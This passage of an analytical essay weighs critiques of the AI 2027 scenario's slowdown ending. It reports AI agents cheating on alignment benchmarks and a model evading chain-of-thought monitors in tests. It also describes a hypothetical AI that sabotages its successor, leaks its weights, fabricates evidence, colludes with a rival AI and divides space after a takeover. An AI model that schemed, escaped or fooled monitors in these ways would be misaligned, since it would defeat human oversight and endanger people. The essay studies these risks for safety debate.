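| All 100 teams build the system | 12 months | None |
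| 20 of the 100 teams work on safety | 15 months | 300 team-months |
| The company doubles to 200 teams, 40 of them on safety | 7.5 months | 300 team-months |
| 100 teams, and a rival will finish in 13 months | 13 months | 100 team-months |
| The same race with everyone working at half speed | 26 months | 100 team-months |

The fastest project in the table finds the flaw that the slowest one misses. The company in the fourth row is hurt by its rival, because matching the rival's date leaves it only 100 team-months to spare. Slowing both companies equally gives it twice as many months, but its teams get half as much done in each. Delaying only the rival by two months would solve the problem, and so would persuading the company to finish second.

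The example assumes that safety work divides neatly among teams. If finding the flaw also takes ten months of waiting, say to learn whether good behaviour survives later training, the project that finishes in seven and a half months will miss it however many people it hires. Recent experiments with AI researchers partly show how much of alignment research requires this kind of waiting.

### What automated researchers have achieved

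Researchers at Anthropic have tried to use AI to do more safety work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, addresses how alignment can keep up when models already help to develop their successors. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described an agent that needs little human help to reduce failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then gave agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. The same team says alignment progress is limited by the number of human researchers, who have more promising directions than they can pursue.

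The most detailed results came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to mitigate ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature, then five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents shared their findings and built on each other's code.

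The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. On a benchmark where the untrained model gets 40% and the trained one gets 90%, the method has closed (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 83%. The experimenters took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets only 43%, and a method gets zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the remaining ones on a benchmark the agents had no information about.

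The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved behaviour on the hidden benchmark and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, though, because they could see their scores and try again, while the humans got one attempt. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but these numbers can mislead because the 20% is an average over proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20%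 better than the best human one.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trains on, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. For failures like these, at least, a company could multiply its safety effort many times over without delaying anything.

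The researchers then tried something closer to the slowdown ending, where each AI helps to align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

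This may be less useful against Agent-4. All ten failures already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. They distinguish such work from problems where people have to judge the answer themselves and could miss an automated researcher's errors. OpenBrain faces the second kind of problem. In the race ending, its quick fixes also make the warning signs go away, because Agent-4 becomes more careful. A hidden benchmark can show that a small model hasn't merely learned the test, but it can't rule out that a much smarter model has recognised that it is being tested.

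Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements persist through extensive further training on other tasks. Agent-4 acquires its unwanted goals in that kind of training.

A monitor also found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs, or 2.4%. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. For now, even automated alignment research depends on people being able to read the AIs' reasoning.

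### Readable reasoning is becoming harder to keep

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But its reasoning is harder to monitor, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

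Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide things, so it doesn't show that Astra does so on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. Still, if monitors have access to less of a model's reasoning, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour, although monitors can also flag the model's actions.

OpenAI calls alignment its main defence and monitoring a further layer, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

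The model's design has caused separate alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that lets a model pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so more of its thinking can happen between words. The safety experts who spoke up worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

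Astra still writes out a chain of thought that monitors can read, so none of this amounts to the neuralese of AI 2027. But it somewhat weakens the claim that alignment and oversight can prevent a takeover at any speed of deployment. Readable reasoning is the easiest form of oversight companies have, and competition gives each of them a reason to sacrifice some of that readability for performance.

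In late 2025, a LessWrong reader raised a related doubt in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, arguing that models which reason in words will probably never become superhuman coders, so OpenBrain would have to invent a new readable design before it could build Safer-1. This forecast deserves little weight because it relied on signs that progress was levelling off in 2025, and progress has since sped up. But if the best AIs do stop reasoning in words, the rescue in the slowdown ending depends on first solving an open research problem.

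### What needs a pause and what doesn't

People who think time matters most can reply that OpenBrain could only do its alignment work because the committee voted to slow down, and that a company promising to do the same work at full speed will drop it whenever it gets in the way. The race model supports the prediction about companies. The claim about OpenBrain is only partly true, because some of the measures in the story need much more delay than others.

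| Measure | Can it run alongside development? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure | Yes | AI labour and chips |
| Having weaker models read what stronger ones write | Yes | Computing power |
| Bringing in outside experts and publishing safety cases | Yes, if the company starts early | Secrecy |
| Auditing a model while it is in training | Yes, until an audit fails | Repeating part of the training |
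| Keeping the reasoning in words | Yes, but development may go more slowly | Performance |
| Finding out whether a suspect AI is corrupting its successor | No, the AI has to stop work on the successor | Lead |
| Judging research that no benchmark can score | Not once AIs outrun the people judging them | Lead |

Audits during training fall between oversight alone and a planned slowdown. Anthropic has sketched a procedure in which researchers examine a model at several points in training, using many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for a rough cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable. Because this procedure slows development only when there is evidence of a problem, it is more attractive to a company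 than a fixed waiting period.

Retraining until a model passes an audit works only if the audits are good, and repeated attempts make a pass harder to judge. Suppose an audit catches 90% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one, and each training attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model. A model that passes then has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, chance of being aligned. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, that figure falls to 17%. A long run of failures suggests that the true chance of success is low, so the company should trust the eventual pass less, even though everyone will be most eager to believe it by then.

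The people who put time first are right about the last two rows of the table. Nobody can safely let Agent-4 design Agent-5 while investigating whether Agent-4 is sabotaging the design. But this requires a narrower halt than a pause in AI development. OpenBrain would have to take Agent-4 off the important work and continue with a system it trusts more, which is roughly what the safety team asks for before the vote.

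How much that sets the company back depends on what it has prepared. OpenBrain starts building a readable model and recruits outside experts only after the vote, but it could have done both earlier. Keeping a second line of readable models up to date would have taken chips away from Agent-4, perhaps enough to shrink OpenBrain's two-month lead. But the company could then have switched to a working replacement on the day it became suspicious.

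## The case that the pause in the story would fail

Max Harms thinks OpenBrain's pause probably wouldn't work, whereas people who credit the extra time and people who credit the better methods both accept that it does. He wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* in April 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but he speaks only for himself. He calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. He doesn't object to hopeful stories, and has written one, but he wants writers to label them as exercises in hope.

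### What Harms doubts

In the story, Agent-4 stays in its datacentre because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027, which describes a committee shutting it down. He expects it to copy itself to outside computers and set up dead-man's switches that trigger if OpenBrain shuts it down. It could also campaign for legal personhood. He thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would happily host it in return for help with their economies and international standing.

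A reader commenting on the MIRI piece answered that escaping is riskier than staying. OpenBrain would punish an attempted escape much more harshly than lies about research, and escaped copies would have too little computing power to keep up with rival AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think escape unlikely, but they list reasons they could be wrong. For example, Agent-4 might find it hard to make Agent-5 loyal, and a company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty retraining that doesn't work. Agent-4's choice depends largely on how likely it thinks OpenBrain is to catch it. Waiting looks sensible before the memo, but Agent-4 has much less to lose after the vote, which makes Harms's objection stronger.

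Harms also doubts that presidents would respond to a suspect AI by having a different kind of mind built. In his experience, how seriously people take misalignment depends mostly on what they already believed, and politicians, who are used to managing humans, will probably ask for better oversight instead. He isn't confident of this, because engineers such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman might persuade them otherwise. He expects plenty of warning signs, including AIs that try to escape and lie to their operators, but thinks only alignment researchers will care. So unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worry that a company wouldn't catch its AI, he worries that catching it wouldn't change much.

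His third doubt is about OpenBrain's lead. He thinks it very wrong to depict one company three months or more ahead of its American rivals, because ideas spread when researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results, and when spies steal them. One of the scenario's authors replied that he also now saw the race as closer, but expected some company to regain a lead of a couple of months. If a company pauses without a lead, its rivals overtake it. If America and China both pause, Harms expects people who oppose the pause to take models to other countries, and both governments to continue development in secret. He concludes that only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get.

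He would still slow down, but for decades rather than months. He thinks people will probably be safe if the world reaches 2050 without handing control to AI. Researchers already learn useful things about alignment from existing models, so he sees no need to rush to build stronger ones to study. He also wants people to work on problems such as climate change and geopolitical stability, since there would be no superintelligence to solve them during a long pause.

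Harms doesn't expect the world to adopt his remedy, a pause that every country would have to keep to for decades. In the comments, he writes that he thinks we will die within 25 years. Another commenter put the chance of a coordinated pause of more than three decades at about 3%. Harms agreed that the world isn't heading for one, but he dislikes putting odds on something people can still influence. His remedy would require far more cooperation than the pause in the story, which he considers miraculous because he doubts that two governments could keep to it without cheating. He may be right about both the remedy and the cheating, but then his critique offers little guidance to a committee that can only slow down one company.

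Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, people can test alignment methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. A few extra months would allow more tests on weak AIs, but the methods would still be untested on the first strong one.

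### Where the rescue could break

OpenBrain is lucky to suspect Agent-4 at all. Its best evidence is that adding noise to Agent-4 improves some of its alignment work. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Agent-4 anticipated this test and deliberately did badly on some unrelated tasks too, so that the noise would seem to help everywhere. But it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use for comparison.

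Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming. The AI might not need to lie or hold back much to make its successor loyal, and the company might have less expertise than OpenBrain, though it might also have more. Monitoring would also be incomplete. If a company spends 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power per token as Agent-4, it can check only about a tenth of what Agent-4 computes. If OpenBrain misses the signs, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 even though nobody voted to race.

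OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, which creates a different danger. Agent-4 could train Safer-1 to leave certain plans out of its written reasoning. OpenBrain's researchers would then rely on that misleading reasoning when choosing how to train Safer-2, and would trust Safer-2 to check Safer-3, so one act of sabotage in October could corrupt every later model.

OpenBrain's precautions, such as paraphrasing Safer-1's reasoning, make this harder. Safer-1's thoughts also reveal that it is misaligned, which is mildly reassuring because a skilled saboteur would probably have made them look better. Still, this seems the most avoidable risk in the ending. The safety team had asked for Agent-3 to design the replacement, which would have been slower but wouldn't have involved the suspect model.

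OpenBrain takes about three months to find a training method that gives Safer-2 the right goals, and it judges each attempt by reading the model's thoughts. Harms warns that selecting hard for agents that seem safe is still what alignment researchers call "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training an AI against the tool that is supposed to expose it. OpenBrain avoids training the thoughts directly. But if it discards every version with alarming thoughts and keeps the first one without them, that model may have good goals, or it may have bad goals that it doesn't write down.

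If the search for a method failed and people noticed, OpenBrain would reach January behind DeepCent, with a model people could read but not trust. The committee could let DeepCent pull away, adopt a quick fix as DeepCent does, or try again for the deal that diplomats failed to reach in December. If the search failed without anyone noticing, OpenBrain would carry on as it does in the story.

Kokotajlo himself doubts that three months would be enough. In a July 2026 podcast interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said he expects developers to have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training with a different design. A smart AI can hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing to find and fix every fault. He also thinks developers probably can't build an aligned superintelligence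 at maximum speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts.

He adds that most things take more than three months. That argument is weak when AIs do the research. At Safer-1's multiplier of 20, three months yield as much algorithmic progress as five years without AI. If the multiplier rose steadily to Agent-4's 70 by January, three months would yield about 11 years' worth. Alignment research probably speeds up less, because people have to judge the results. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't solve alignment, so even on generous assumptions, OpenBrain succeeds with less work than he would expect it to need.

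The plan also needs an AI that reasons in readable English to become as capable as Agent-4. A LessWrong post from late 2025 doubted that this would happen. It assumed that a superhuman coder must have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person 800 hours, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can lengthen the tasks a model can manage by a factor of at most 20. The model would therefore have to manage 40-hour tasks before reinforcement learning began. Extrapolating from earlier models, the post estimated that reaching that level would take about 5,000 trillion tokens of text, while all the posts on Facebook might contain 140 trillion.

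The post's estimate is very uncertain, though. Its central figure for the initial training was 6.6 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, with a range from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³². The post treated about 2 × 10²⁷ as feasible, which is just above the bottom of that range, so its figures don't rule out a readable superhuman coder. If the doubt is right anyway, OpenBrain has to find another readable design before DeepCent gets too far ahead, or go back to one that nobody can read.

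The last weak point is that AIs write most of Safer-4's safety case. By April 2028, almost half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed. *AI 2027* describes the alignment team as having one chance to get Safer-4 right, because if it is misaligned, they will find out too late.

The July treaty shows how little people would notice if Safer-4 were misaligned. DeepCent-2 makes its secret offer deniably, perhaps through hints in its public writing, and the White House learns of it only because Safer-4 reports it. A misaligned Safer-4 could make the same deal for its own benefit and mention only the peace treaty. Americans couldn't tell until Consensus-1 acted whether it was like the one in the race ending, which kills almost everyone.

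Five things have to go right after the vote: Agent-4 has to stay contained, it has to leave Safer-1 uncorrupted, a readable model has to become capable enough, the new training has to work, and alignment has to survive the handovers to Safer-4. If each had an 80% chance, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five would be about one in three. At 60% each, it would be about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how someone could find every step plausible and still expect the pause to fail.

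### An Agent-4 that fights back

Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending is flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when the humans shut it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores what else it might do. The main changes in this variant are that Agent-4 resists and that two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. Alignment is also slightly easier, and the American government is somewhat more competent.

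In September 2027, Agent-4 sees a significant risk that OpenBrain will catch it. Agent-4 helps run the company's cybersecurity, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed, and a copy of Agent-4 reaches DeepCent. The Chinese model there, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two secretly cooperate, and Agent-4's insights turn Deep-1 into a much stronger model, Deep-2.

In October someone leaks the memo, as in the original story. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the President orders OpenBrain and Elaris to let their AIs test each other. Elaris's model, Elara-3, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be sure. The President orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway, because it is more likely than not misaligned. China freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 first gets its weights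 out to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small datacentres around the world.

On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes its weights on every platform it can reach. It tells leaders in dozens of countries that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. America threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections, but more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4. Some let it aim their drones and missiles. It also works with terrorists on biological weapons.

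Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if American AI development continues. When America responds with restraint, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Humans will keep Earth but permanently lose three-quarters of space. The White House accepts. To enforce the public part of the deal, an arms-control treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months of 2028.

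The shutdown removes Agent-4 from OpenBrain's datacentres, but it still exists elsewhere. People survive largely because a competitor already had a mostly aligned AI, which neither the vote nor the pause produced. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which he says is part of why Elaris succeeds. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose to have it hold partly because that version was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar upheavals in the group's role-playing exercises.

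Once Agent-4 has escaped, slowing down can backfire. The author thinks that if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake Agent-4 and Deep-2, they would eventually have taken over. An American pause in November would have given them that time, unless it also stopped the copies running abroad. OpenBrain's safety team therefore had good reason to want Agent-4 stopped while it was still in one company's datacentres.

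### Why slow down anyway?

Kokotajlo and his coauthors concede much of this, including the luck and the optimistic assumptions about alignment. They wrote the slowdown ending partly to provoke people more optimistic than they are into explaining what success would look like. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said that, all things considered, he did not expect people to solve these problems in time.

The group's Plan A would let a pause continue indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved, whereas OpenBrain's pause can last only until DeepCent gets too far ahead. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A, and that the group gives something like the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. The authors' views are closer to Harms's than their slowdown ending suggests, but they still think the committee should vote to slow down.

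Someone could object that a pause likely to fail isn't worth the risk of losing to China. Let *m* be the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and assume that racing with a misaligned Agent-4 always ends in takeover. Let *s* be the chance that a pause then saves the situation. If Agent-4 is actually fine, the pause is a mistake, and *c* is the chance that it ruins an outcome that would have been good, for example by handing China the lead or starting a war. Slowing down is better when

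*ms* > (1 − *m*)*c*, so *c* < *sm*/(1 − *m*).

The table gives the largest risk *c* that would still be worth taking:

| Chance that Agent-4 is misaligned | If the pause works 10% of the time | If it works 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% | Any risk |

Harms's doubts lower *s*, and they matter most when the committee is unsure whether Agent-4 is misaligned. If the chance of misalignment is 50%, a pause that works one time in ten isn't worth a 20% risk of ruining a good outcome. If the chance is 80%, the same pause is clearly worth it. The members who voted to race pointed out that DeepCent was two months behind, but beating DeepCent helps America only if Agent-4 is aligned.

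## The case that danger depends on how AI is released and adopted

The committee's choice decides humanity's future only if an AI can be that dangerous while it is still inside one company's datacentres. Several critics doubt that it can be, or think the story neglects the effects of customers, regulators and rivals. They disagree about whether slower release would help.

### Capability and power

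Two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. They suggest giving each system only the permissions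 it needs, monitoring it, adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and having simpler, more reliable AIs oversee stronger ones.

They think people will have time to do this because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer models can fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was relying partly on doctors having already suspected sepsis.

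Slow adoption gives people time to correct an AI's faults because it has to do small jobs well before anyone trusts it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand real-world driving from one round to the next. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

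Agent-5 would pass such tests, however, because it does every job superbly, and a patient AI could keep doing so until adoption was complete. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help people detect it. But the failures in their examples are visible. They acknowledge that regulators have done worse with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. A plot that causes no harm until the end would be even harder to catch.

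They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap here because the armed forces are major early adopters in both endings. A general who fears that China will adopt AI first may deploy it on less evidence than a hospital would want.

Some harms don't depend on adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They mean people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the same seems to apply to an AI that escaped and acted for itself.

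Their remedy is resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from attacks. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for more than a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. But they accept that testing models before release could help if defenders used the extra time to prepare, so a short delay in release can fit their view.

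### What they would reject in both endings

By this account, both endings depend on an implausible step before the vote, when OpenBrain's AIs begin advancing rapidly toward superintelligence without leaving the datacentre. Narayanan and Kapoor think AIs would need knowledge that can only be obtained outside it. Some is know-how that firms have never written down. Some would have to come from experiments on people and institutions, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and societies won't let AI developers run these as fast as they like.

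*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that AIs improving their own design could not remove these outside limits. The guide therefore considers superintelligence an unlikely result of self-improvement, but admits that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AIs do achieve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also doubt that Agent-5 could win over the committee so easily. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity wouldn't change their minds, since people often give to charity anyway. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools,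 including AI, so an AI should be compared with people who are using one. But using AI would help the committee only if it had one it could trust, and in the race ending it doesn't.

They would find the speed of the factory boom just as implausible. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently before they gained much from it. In AI 2027, superintelligent AIs do the redesigning and direct each worker, so the comparison with electricity will convince only readers who already doubt that such AIs will exist.

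Narayanan and Kapoor might find more to like in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory and has weaker models read its messages, which is the kind of control they recommend. But the outcome later depends entirely on Safer-4 being aligned, and the government concentrates American AI in one project. Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power a danger in itself, so they would rather make capable AI more widely available.

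### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the AI 2027 team. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft. The article lists 11 points of agreement. An important term in the article is strong AGI, which means AIs that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

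AI 2027 grants that AI will broadly be a normal technology until then. As AI automates parts of jobs, people will shift to other tasks, and industries will hand over work to AI gradually. AI 2027 also agrees that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from AI, learn its weaknesses and build defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nothing would be normal if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They accept that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AIs will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests fail to detect. Both sides say that today's AIs should not control datacentres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

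They still disagree about how anyone would get to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will build it in a laboratory, because developing it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AIs automate AI research. In the article, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier.

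They also disagree about whether people could control such systems without aligning them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect controls other than alignment to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the original essay's claims, including that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

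Narayanan and Kapoor usually place the risks of AI in its deployment, but they agree with AI 2027 that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. Slower release would not prevent this. Both camps want companies to tell the public about capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, and safety incidents. In the scenario, OpenBrain mostly fails to do so until someone leaks a memo.

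### Why frequent release might be safer

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, goes further and treats withholding models as a danger. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he says he is optimistic that people can build AIs that follow the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they did. He worries more about partial success than total failure, because a company might align a model well enough to sell it and discover only later that it fails badly in rare situations.

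One of his risky scenarios is "pure internal deployment", in which a company keeps its best models to itself and uses them to train the next ones. He compares such models to animals that evolve on an isolated island, like the venomous vipers of Brazil's Snake Island. The models could turn out to be vulnerable or dangerous in ways that are hard to predict. He thinks no amount of internal testing can reproduce the complexity of real use, and gives the example of an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users too much.

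Public use can reveal faults that testing misses. For example, if a fault appeared once in 100,000 conversations, a team that tested 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million conversations with customers would produce it about ten times, though someone would still have to notice and report it.

Barak also worries about a company with no close competitors, because it can keep its best models secret without losing customers to a rival. If two companies have similar models, the one that releases its model gains customers and resources, so both have a reason to release. He expects many companies to release new models often, each only slightly different from the last, rather than a leap like the one from Agent-3 to Agent-4.

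OpenBrain fits his warning closely because it has a comfortable lead and keeps its best models for its own research. Slowing release without slowing internal research would widen the gap between the models the company relies on and the ones outsiders have tested. At Agent-4's research multiplier of 50, even a short delay in release would widen that gap a lot.

That speed also limits what frequent release could achieve. By the time customers had found a fault in one model, OpenBrain might be using a very different one. Customers are also more likely to find accidental faults than deliberate deception, since an AI like Agent-4 would have good reason to serve them well. Kokotajlo told Barak that each generation might only appear better aligned, because tests are imperfect and the faults they miss could be getting worse. And release comes too late to catch an AI that does harm during a company's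 own testing, as happened in 2026.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Machines of Faithful Obedience* thought companies might well deploy AIs they knew to be misaligned, even after catching them trying to escape or sabotage research. A race would make this more likely. Exposing faults would then help only if customers or regulators could force the company to act on them.

Barak acknowledges that wide and rapid deployment also makes it easier for bad actors to get AI, and that market pressure alone won't produce enough safety work. He wants companies to compensate by overinvesting in safety, and to make models extremely reliable before using them where failure would be serious.

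### Could widespread defences stop a takeover?

Vitalik Buterin wants to slow the most advanced AI but spread defensive technology quickly. In his July 2025 response to AI 2027, he accepts most of the story for the sake of argument, up to the point where the AI kills everyone. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, which seems odd in a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

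He starts with the biological weapons that kill most people in the race ending. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, he suggests. Tests that told people at once when they were infected might cut it by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. Dividing that number by 18 gives one or fewer, so outbreaks would tend to die out. But the three factors are rough guesses, and Consensus-1 could design its weapons with the filters in mind. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter a powerful AI from attacking, though he doesn't promise a clean victory for humans.

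He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run, since software developers could use bug-finding AIs to fix their code before attackers see it. He proposes that people protect themselves from manipulation with AIs that run on their own devices and act in their interests. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. If time were short, he would focus on getting such protection to politicians, civil servants and programmers.

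Kokotajlo asked who would build these loyal AIs in the race ending. No rival has an aligned AI nearly as capable as OpenBrain's, and he imagines OpenBrain absorbing, joining with or crushing its competitors. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, also worried that the AIs would sabotage the defences they developed. Kokotajlo pointed out that even with secure computer networks, a country like France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

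Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would appear in time even without sabotage. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem arose. Buterin could reply that this is a reason to start building defences now, but the example is still evidence against defences appearing on their own.

The argument also depends on how far behind the defenders would be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag is probably too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the work needed to align an AI to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine if an AI needs several years to build the physical means for a takeover. Slower industrial adoption would therefore help Buterin's plan, as long as somebody else has an aligned AI and can use it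 freely.

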